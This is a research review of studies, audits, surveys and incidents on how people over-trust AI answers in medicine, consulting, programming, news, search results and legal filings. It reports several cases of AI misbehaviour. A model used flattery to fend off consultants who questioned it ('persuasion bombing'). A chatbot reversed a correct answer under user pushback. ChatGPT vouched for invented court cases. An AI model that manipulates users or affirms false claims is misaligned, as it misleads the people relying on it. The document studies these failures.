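*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a preprint later published in NEJM AI, tested people without medical training. The researchers had GPT-3, a now long-obsolete model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a website where doctors reply, and added no errors of their own. Four doctors rated the answers, which the researchers then sorted into high and low accuracy.

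One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The model's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor on the website said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drain. The model's cautious answer probably sounds at least as sensible as the doctor's to someone without medical knowledge.

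In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers to be valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. If "not valid" counts as a rejection, they rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.5 and a criterion of about 1.4. They were about as poor at telling good answers from bad as the people who solved puzzles for Shaw and Nave, and somewhat more inclined to accept answers. They also said they were about as likely to follow the low-accuracy advice as the high-accuracy advice, with average ratings of 3.85 and 4.00 out of 5.

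Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may have been better than that label suggests. An answer could receive it because most of the doctors rated it "maybe" accurate, even if none of them called it wrong. The doctors also knew that AI had written the answers, which may have biased their ratings. Six other doctors who did not know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between AI and human answers, whereas three of the original four, who knew the source, rated the AI's answers much lower. Different people did the two sets of ratings, so knowing the source may not be the only reason for the difference. But if it made the original doctors too harsh, the participants were right to accept some of the answers that the study classed as low-accuracy.

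In a separate experiment, Shekar and colleagues labelled answers as coming from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor helped by AI. People trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the label had no reliable effect on their trust in inaccurate ones.

### Members of the public asking for medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied the whole exchange between a person and a language model. This includes explaining the symptoms, which people don't have to do when they rate a finished answer to someone else's question. The study gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios in which they had symptoms at home, such as a persistent headache. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their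 choice. Some discussed the scenario with one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the rest used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, which implies that a little under half of the control group's responses included one.

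In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 65.7 to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model, with an average of about 69%. That average is about 26 percentage points lower than when the models worked from the full scenario. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in participants' final answers. About half of the people who were given a relevant condition therefore left it out of their answer, or more than half if some participants thought of one without the model's help.

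Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the person mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to say. An answer to an incomplete description can be reasonable for the symptoms mentioned and still be wrong for the patient. The patient can't easily flag the error because they don't know that the symptom they left out mattered.

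Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history agreed with the one they finally accepted. Most tests of medical AI supply the equivalent of a completed history, so they don't measure how well the AI can take one, which matters a great deal with real patients.

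Participants had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on a list drawn up by a panel of doctors. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on it. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added very little. The models' mistakes were also not always easy to see. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one reply, so neither could notice the contradiction.

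A few participants steered the conversation away from a mistake, and one seems to have held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it. Non-experts can therefore sometimes check an answer, but most participants did not do so effectively.

Even patients who describe their symptoms perfectly can get wrong advice about what to do. When given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. People who used the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which a newer product, ChatGPT Health, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

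Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and current models may be better at asking about missing symptoms. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill. Someone who is actually ill knows more about their symptoms than a written scenario can convey and has a stronger reason to get the answer right, but may also be frightened or in pain.

### Consultants and the case that AI got wrong

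*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), the best-known trial in business consulting, studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants who had the model did more work, faster and to a higher standard than those without it.

The researchers designed a business problem that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong and gave it to other consultants. The consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews pointed to a different answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose correctly. With GPT-4, 70% did, and with GPT-4 and a short training session on using it, 60% did. Assuming GPT-4 helped nobody on this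 problem, it led 17% of those who would have been right alone to the wrong answer in the group without training, and 29% in the group with training.

These consultants had professional experience and all the information they needed to find the error, and they did well on the problem without the model. The result is therefore better evidence of overreliance than the film experiments, in which few people could have known the answer. The training did not help, and may have made people more willing to rely on the model. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 and would probably solve this problem, but better models still get some problems wrong, and consultants have no list of which ones.

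Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff tried to expose mistakes in an AI's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used techniques such as flattery to persuade them. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". Professionals can therefore face the same kind of pressure as the participants who gave in to Liu and colleagues' chatbot.

### Programmers and code that can be run

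Programmers can often check whether an answer works by running it, an advantage that doctors and consultants mostly lack. But this doesn't help programmers who only read the answer. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones for 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers didn't plant any of these errors, and the version of ChatGPT they tested is now very old.

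They then asked 12 programmers to compare human and ChatGPT answers. The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time and preferred those answers 35% of the time, partly because they were thorough and well written. The programmers tended to notice obvious errors but miss those they could find only by running code or checking documentation. Twelve people are too few to give a precise rate, but the cost-benefit theory predicts this pattern.

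In 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a trial of 16 experienced developers doing real work on large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each of 246 tasks. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and many of those they accepted needed cleaning up. The laboratory volunteers, by contrast, followed most of the advice they consulted.

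The developers may have rejected sound code as well as faulty code, and the trial did not count the mistakes they let through, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that they were good at spotting errors. They also misjudged the tools' effect on their speed. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which have since improved considerably, so the slowdown may not apply today.

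Running code also reveals only some errors. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, a 2023 study with 47 participants, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. A program with a security flaw usually works normally until someone attacks it, so running it gives the programmer no reason to look further.

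### Does knowledge help, or does testing?

The clearest evidence that knowledge helps comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

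| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made much difference only when the system's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced ones departed from 20.3% of the right suggestions and corrected 19.8% of the wrong ones, so their disagreement was little indication that a suggestion was wrong. The very experienced ones departed from 17.7% of the right suggestions and corrected 45.5% of the wrong ones. They were better at telling which suggestions were wrong, not just more inclined to disagree, since they rejected slightly fewer of the right ones.

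The participants had only the image and could not test a rating during the experiment, so the experienced group's advantage must have come from what they knew or how they examined it. The advantage was limited, as they still got more than half of the affected images wrong. The study had no group without suggestions, so some of those images may have been difficult for everyone.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, also reports that among health professionals, junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with incorrect AI output. People with less knowledge also have more to gain when the advice is right. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used a language model put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, 85.3%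 of the students with the model found the diagnosis, while none of those without it did. A novice who accepts all AI advice may therefore do better on average than one who refuses it, yet still miss nearly all of its errors.

Testing also protects people who don't suspect an error. They would not find it by reading, but they will notice if the program crashes when they run it. This should help novices as well as experts, though experts are more likely to know which tests to run and what a strange result means.

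The consultants' case shows that being able to check an answer isn't enough. They could have compared GPT-4's answer with the interview notes, but that meant doing much of the analysis themselves, and the task didn't require it. Programmers often have to run their code as part of the job. Doctors get results from blood tests and scans, but these may arrive days later, and whether a patient recovers may not show whether the diagnosis was right.

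The developers in the METR trial knew their projects well and could run the code, so their caution could have come from either advantage. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same flawed code to novices and experts and let only half of each group run it.

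## Audits of answers and records of real conversations

Experiments measure how readily people accept wrong answers, but not how many they encounter in ordinary use. To find that out, researchers can audit a system by checking its answers one by one, or search logs of real conversations for mistakes and users' reactions. Audits involve no users, and logs rarely show for certain which answers were wrong, so the two kinds of evidence have to be read together.

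### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran an audit with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about current affairs to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists assessed 2,709 of the answers.

Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide, describes a significant issue as something that could materially mislead the user. A true statement with a bad citation can qualify, so the 45% is not the share of answers that were wrong. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Some answers had more than one of these.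 Including lesser issues, the journalists found problems in 81% of the answers.

The 45% also depends heavily on one product. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants had them in 30 to 37%. All four had serious accuracy problems at similar rates, 18 to 22%, so "about one in five" better summarizes how often they got something seriously wrong. The journalists had also asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible. Few ordinary users would do that, and it gave the assistants another way to fail.

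Many of the errors were small. Gemini told the BBC that a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned their sale and supply. ChatGPT said there were seven bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", but that was the figure for the UK alone. Perplexity reworded a union leader's remark about pay cuts and left it in quotation marks. A reader would have to know the subject or open the source to notice any of these errors.

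The rate varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. Assistants did worst on fast-changing stories, where readers are also least likely to know the current facts.

They also almost never refused to answer, and a refusal is at least a failure that the user can see. Of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added, they refused 17.

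The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024. The share of answers in which its own journalists found a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The share with significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%, and with a few hundred answers in each round, that drop could be due to chance. In the later round, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since replaced both. The audit's error rates are therefore more than a year out of date, but its examples are still a good guide to what a subtle error looks like.

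### AI summaries in search results

More recent audits have focused on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Google says more than two billion people see them. Some of these people may not realise that a machine wrote the summaries.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the test, which used hard factual questions with known answers. Of 1,609 overviews that Google's Gemini 3 model wrote in early 2026, 91% gave the right answer. But only 39% of the total gave the right answer and had support in the cited text for every other claim. Another 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim.

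Nobody checked whether those extra claims were true. Some of the 52% must have combined a right answer with a false detail, while others were accurate but badly sourced. Oumi's software also checked only the passage each link pointed to, so it may have marked a claim as unsupported when another part of the page supported it.

Oumi also compared overviews from Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on a small sample of 158 questions. The share of correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, which made the newer overviews harder to verify.

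*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined overviews for searches that were trending in the United States in March and April 2026. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. For 7.0%, the text the researchers could retrieve did not address the claim, so it may well have been true.

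An overview appeared for 13.7% of the 55,393 searches, and each contained about 13 claims on average. If the conflicts were independent, about 42% of overviews would contain at least one claim that its own source contradicted (1 − 0.959¹³). The figure would be lower if the conflicts were concentrated in a few overviews.

In the most recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (September 2026) searched Google for 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors wrote scoring criteria for each question. Google showed an AI overview for 96.4% of them. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the doctors' criteria. In a sample, it had agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another.

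The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs. Where the doctors had listed a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made it. The doctors wrote their criteria to assess chatbot conversations, and a summary of under 300 words can't cover everything they wanted, so many of the points lost for completeness may not have mattered to the person asking. Even so, omissions seem to be a larger problem in these overviews than false statements, and readers are less likely to notice them.

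Checking the sources would often not have helped. After correcting for their software's mistakes, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. One overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages gave. Overviews lacked citations more often on questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%).

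An overview's accuracy was also unrelated to how well its sources supported it. Noise in the two automated measures could hide a weak link between them. But on these questions, a reader who confirmed that a source supported the overview would have learned little about whether the advice was right.

The three audits found that 11%, 33% and 43% of claims were unsupported. They used different questions, software and definitions of a claim, so the spread doesn't show that the overviews got worse during the year. None of the figures is a rate of false claims.

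### Failures that users did not flag

The audits don't show what people did with the answers. Potts and Sudhof looked for evidence of this in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. They sampled 100,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when the service ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

AI models labelled the conversations in two stages. Three models first read each conversation turn by turn and marked signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of those signals, but not the conversation, and decided whether something had failed and whether the user had reacted.

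| Label | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user reacted to the problem | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems and not others | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible: the user did not react | 49,368 | 79% |
| No failure | 37,443 | – |

About 63% of the conversations contained a failure. Failures also included answers that missed the point or left the user's problem unsolved, so this figure is not a rate of factual error. A developer who relied on complaints and corrections would have found only the visible and mixed cases, about a fifth of the total.

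Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight categories, and a conversation could belong to more than one. Four of them matter most here:

- In a confidence trap, the chatbot states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user does not challenge it. The three-hour gap between doses of paracetamol would belong here.
- In a silent mismatch, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a question that the user didn't ask, and neither side remarks on it.
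- In a walkaway, the user stops writing although the chatbot has not met their need.
- In a partial recovery, the user or the chatbot notices a problem and fixes only some of it.

The walkaway was the most common category. Silent mismatches and confidence traps also each outnumbered all visible failures combined. Visible failures were most overrepresented in software development, where users can run the code and see it fail.

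### What the silence means

The labelling instructions describe the user in an invisible failure as leaving "with a false sense of success". A log can't show this, since a user may notice a mistake and say nothing. The 79% is therefore the share of failures that went unflagged, and the share of users who were deceived could be much smaller.

Many of these users also had no opportunity to object within the record, since 63% of the sampled conversations contain only one user message and flagging a failure normally takes a second. Any failure in such a conversation is invisible almost by definition. In longer conversations, the share of failures that are invisible falls to 50%, which is a fairer estimate of how often people let a failure pass when they were still there to object. It may be somewhat low, since some people will have written again because the first answer was wrong.

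The labels are another source of doubt. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the final labels, but both were reading the same report of signals, which makes agreement easier. When they worked from the conversations alone, they agreed on 86%. Agreement was weaker on some of the individual signals in that report. On whether the chatbot had made a factual error, Cohen's κ was only 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Potts and Sudhof read some conversations themselves to develop the categories, but all these figures compare one AI with another rather than with human judgement, so they can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

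These problems affect the exact percentages more than the broad result. Even if the figure were 50%, relying only on users' objections to find a system's failures would miss many of them.

### The same prompts with newer models

Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern was limited to old models by having four newer ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) answer the prompts from 2,000 one-message conversations. The original answers had failed 41.7% of the time, and the new ones failed less than 10%.

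This is good evidence of a large improvement, though the new rate may be an underestimate. Potts and Sudhof point out that Opus 4.6 could judge the old answers reliably because it was far more capable than the models that wrote them. It had no such advantage over the new models, one of which was Opus 4.6 itself, and a model is likely to miss errors that it would make itself.

The 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the 63% for the full sample. If one-message conversations generally failed 41.7% of the time, the total could reach 63% only if about 98% of the longer ones contained a failure. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to go wrong, but a rate that high suggests that almost any long exchange would count as a failure under this labelling.

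Potts and Sudhof also report that the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This is largely due to the design, since no user saw the new answers or could reply to them. The rerun shows that newer models fail less often on these prompts, but it does not show whether people today flag a larger or smaller share of the failures they encounter. Signal detection theory gives some reason to expect a smaller share, since people grow less suspicious as errors become rare, but testing that would require recent conversations with real users.

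### Skilled users

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, examined whether failures are more visible when the user is more skilled at working with a chatbot. They drew about 27,000 conversations from a larger version of WildChat that runs to July 2025, and used the same method to label failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each user's fluency, meaning their skill with AI, from minimal to high. The main analysis leaves out two large batches of unusual conversations, one built on a popular template for writing image prompts and the other apparently from an automated agent in an online game.

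| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Share that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Conversations with at least one unflagged failure | 21% | 26% |

The last row is calculated from the others and counts mixed conversations as well as invisible ones. Highly fluent users flagged a far larger share of their failures, but they had so many more failures that slightly more of their conversations contained one they didn't flag. Their tasks were harder, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale compared with 1.5 for the least fluent group, and they succeeded at complex tasks more often.

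The study can't show that teaching people to use AI well would make them flag more errors, because its fluency ratings came from the same conversations as its failure labels. Passive acceptance of the chatbot's answers was the strongest sign of low fluency. A user who silently accepted a wrong answer would therefore tend to receive both a low fluency rating and an invisible failure label for the same behaviour, so part of the relationship between fluency and invisible failures is circular. Researchers could avoid this by rating people's fluency in one set of conversations and counting their failures in another.

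### Checking documents and code

In *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic studied how users of its AI model, Claude, check answers. The study covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. An automated tool recorded whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, including three relevant to catching errors: checking facts, questioning Claude's reasoning and pointing out missing context.

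In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced a document, code, an interactive tool or something similar. People in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. With this many conversations, the differences are probably too large to be chance.

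One explanation Anthropic offers is that work that looks finished seems not to need questioning. That would fit the experiments in which longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. Anthropic also gives two less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and people may test the work outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. If a programmer runs the code, finds a bug and fixes it by hand, the log contains no sign of that check.

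People who refined Claude's work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who did not, and four times as likely to point out missing context. These are correlations too. Longer conversations give people more chances to object, and an objection usually makes the conversation longer.

### How people object when they do

Flags are not always easy to recognise. Erdal's (2025) master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, examines 24 WildChat conversations in which users noticed an error and pursued it over several messages, six of them closely.

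Some users stated the correct information, while others suggested it more tentatively. One user, given the wrong catalogue number for the asteroid Perdix, asked, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Others told the chatbot it was wrong without supplying the right answer, or tested it with a question they already knew the answer to. Some asked it to explain itself, for example by asking whether it had hallucinated. Some complained, like the user who kept receiving bad links to a laptop support page and said they would have to find the page themselves.

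A question that a user asks to test the AI looks like any other question unless the reader knows what the user knows. Software that searches for words such as "wrong" would miss it, and an AI annotator might too. Some failures that seem unflagged in a log may therefore have been flagged in a way that nobody recognised.

The chatbot's reaction is no better a guide to whether the user was right, because an apology in a log may show only that someone expressed doubt. Erdal describes an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot said that 9,791 is not a prime number. When asked whether it was sure, it apologised and correctly said that the number is prime. When asked again, it apologised and returned to the wrong answer.

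The 24 conversations can't be used to estimate how often people object. Erdal searched for exchanges in which the user raised a problem at least twice, which excludes anyone who corrected the chatbot once and moved on, and left out conversations containing code. The errors also had to be ones that the user could recognise at once, because they already knew the fact or because a link did not work. Three of the six conversations that Erdal analyses closely involve faulty links.

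## Surveys and case reports

Chat logs don't record what people do outside the chat. A user who looks up an answer elsewhere, finds a mistake and doesn't report it looks the same in a log as one who believed the answer. Researchers can use surveys to ask about these checks, though the replies depend on memory and honesty. Case reports start from an error that somebody eventually caught, and show who had missed it before then.

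### Trust

Many people seem to find chatbot answers helpful without being confident that they are right. In April 2026, Pew Research Center reported that only 18% of Americans who get health information from chatbots called it extremely or very accurate, according to Healthcare Dive. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults that June, in which 47% of such users found the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% found it somewhat helpful. The two surveys identified users differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

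Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) reports a broader survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February. About half (49%) said they used chatbots. Of these users, 58% said chatbots helped "how informed you are" and 10% said chatbots hurt it. Among people who did not use chatbots, 45% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason, so studies of users may miss the most doubtful people. None of these published results covers whether users check chatbots' answers.

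### How often people say they check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 and asked them to describe in their own words whether they checked AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable reply, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. Some of the checks were for grammar, tone or relevance, so fewer than 75% may have been checking facts. People who didn't check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the AI, or that checking would use up the time the AI saved. A few checked at first but stopped as their trust grew, as the attention model of complacency would predict.

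For a much larger study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to TechInformed, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) adds that over half reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much. The second figure can't include mistakes that people hadn't discovered.

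The 66% is compatible with the 75% in the American survey, because a person who checks some answers and accepts others could truthfully report both. The 66% counts people rather than answers, so it does not measure the share of AI answers at work that go unchecked.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people who work mainly with information about specific pieces of work instead of general habits, and collected 936 examples of AI use. People more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in their own abilities reported more. Some described checking the AI's sources or consulting independent ones, while others said they lacked the time. Kelley and colleagues point out that the survey had primed people to think about critical thinking, which may have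 encouraged them to recall or exaggerate it.

Other surveys give very different rates. *Calibrated Trust* cites an index by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users verify AI content. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified some but not all of the time. Another 39 said never and 14 said always, which implies a sample of about 1,000. The table compares these answers with those from *Alignment Debt* (2025), from a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), and from a commercial press release, National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*.

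| Survey | Little or no checking | Always check |
|---|---|---|
| *When Should I Trust This?* | 4% (never) | 1% |
| National Law Review | About 12% (rarely or never) | 17% |
| *Alignment Debt* | 15% (no outside checks) | – |
| Kelley and colleagues | 24% (rarely or never) | 13% |
| F-Secure | 36% (rarely or never) | – |

The surveys used different samples and answer options, so no single row is a good estimate for users in general. The figures for "always" are low and more consistent across surveys, so most people, by their own account, seem to accept at least some answers unchecked.

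### Reported and observed checking

People may overstate how much they check because they think they ought to. In F-Secure's survey, about nine in ten said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 30% said they checked regularly. Company surveys deserve some caution, particularly when the company has something to sell, but respondents had little reason to falsely say that they check less than they think they should.

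Even honest survey responses can give a misleading impression of how often users check AI answers. In an invented example, three-quarters of users check one in five of the answers they receive, and the rest check none. A survey would correctly find that 75% of users check at least sometimes, but if all users received the same number of answers, 85% of those answers would go unchecked.

Users who check only some answers may also skip the ones that contain errors. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The researchers warn that these people may not check an answer whose errors are all hard to spot.

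*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were highly satisfied even with a chatbot whose references were less accurate. In the National Law Review's press release, 46% of AI users said they manually checked sources. The study doesn't prove that those users were exaggerating, because its participants worked on set tasks and may have cared little about a wrong answer.

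*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded link clicks and web searches for both right and wrong answers. When the chatbot did not indicate its uncertainty, people did not check wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. If they were checking the answers that looked suspicious, their suspicion did not reliably identify the wrong ones.

In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) developed a 13-item questionnaire that asks people about habits such as verifying AI output. In the last of their six studies, people with higher scores verified more often and in more ways when fact-checking with a chatbot, and judged more accurately whether its claims were true.

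This is good evidence that self-reports distinguish more careful users from less careful ones, but not that the percentages in surveys are accurate. If everyone claimed to check twice as often as they did, the most careful users would still score highest. To measure the exaggeration, researchers would have to ask people how often they checked a particular set of answers and compare their replies with a complete record of their checks, including searches made outside the chat.

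### Invented cases in court

Court filings are the best-documented cases because judges sometimes explain in writing what went wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, who had researched the brief, asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases.

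The airline's lawyers then told the court that they could not find several of the cited cases. When the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered the lawyers who had cited them to supply copies, they filed text that ChatGPT had made up. Castel later fined those lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The error went uncorrected through a check by Schwartz, a signature by LoDuca and a request for copies. Schwartz's check failed because he used the chatbot that had made the error, and LoDuca signed without checking. The airline's lawyers had more reason to look, since discrediting a precedent would help their client. This fits the cost-benefit theory, although lawyers would normally look up their opponent's cases anyway.

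The rest of a filing can be correct even if it contains an invented citation. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these cases, told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits. Another judge, Linda Kevins, warned that false citations still waste the court's and the other side's time and money.

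Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It held 129 cases around May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*) and 1,545 on 4 June 2026 (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026, a vendor's blog).

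Lawyers may be making these errors more often, but courts may also be looking harder for them or writing about them more. The count also excludes filings in which nobody noticed an invented case or a court let one pass without comment. Nobody can turn the count into an error rate without knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of a computer system that helps enforce the rules for welfare payments. The department had commissioned the review from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The Associated Press reported in October that the review contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic work that did not exist.

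Deloitte could have caught these errors while writing or reviewing the report, and the department could have caught them before publication. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found them only after the report was public. One reference credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject that seemed wrong for her. He was suspicious because he knew the field, but to most readers it would have looked like any other reference.

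Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and issued a corrected version of its report, in which it disclosed using a language model. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Neither statement shows that the model produced every faulty reference, though invented sources are a familiar AI error.

Sharing responsibility for a document does not ensure that anyone checks it. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) surveyed students about using AI for coursework. When students moved from individual to team assignments, reports of no verification rose by 25.2 percentage points to 32.6%, and reports of running tests fell from 33.2% to 13.8%. Some students may have assumed that a teammate would check, but the assignments also differed. Reports of no verification were highest on the first team project (61.4%) and fell on the next two, so working in a team cannot be the whole explanation.

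### The hikers on Mount Shasta

The AI's share of the blame is less clear in the case of three novice hikers who became stranded on California's Mount Shasta in August 2026. They told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for their route and what to pack. The sheriff's office called this a "critical misstep" and said Gemini had advised them to bring far too little food and water, according to CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*.

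The three men set off from base camp at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, expecting to reach the summit in eight hours. Rangers advise hikers to turn back by noon, but they continued and reached the top at 7 p.m. They got lost in the dark, one injured his knee, and they spent the night in a canyon before rescuers reached them.

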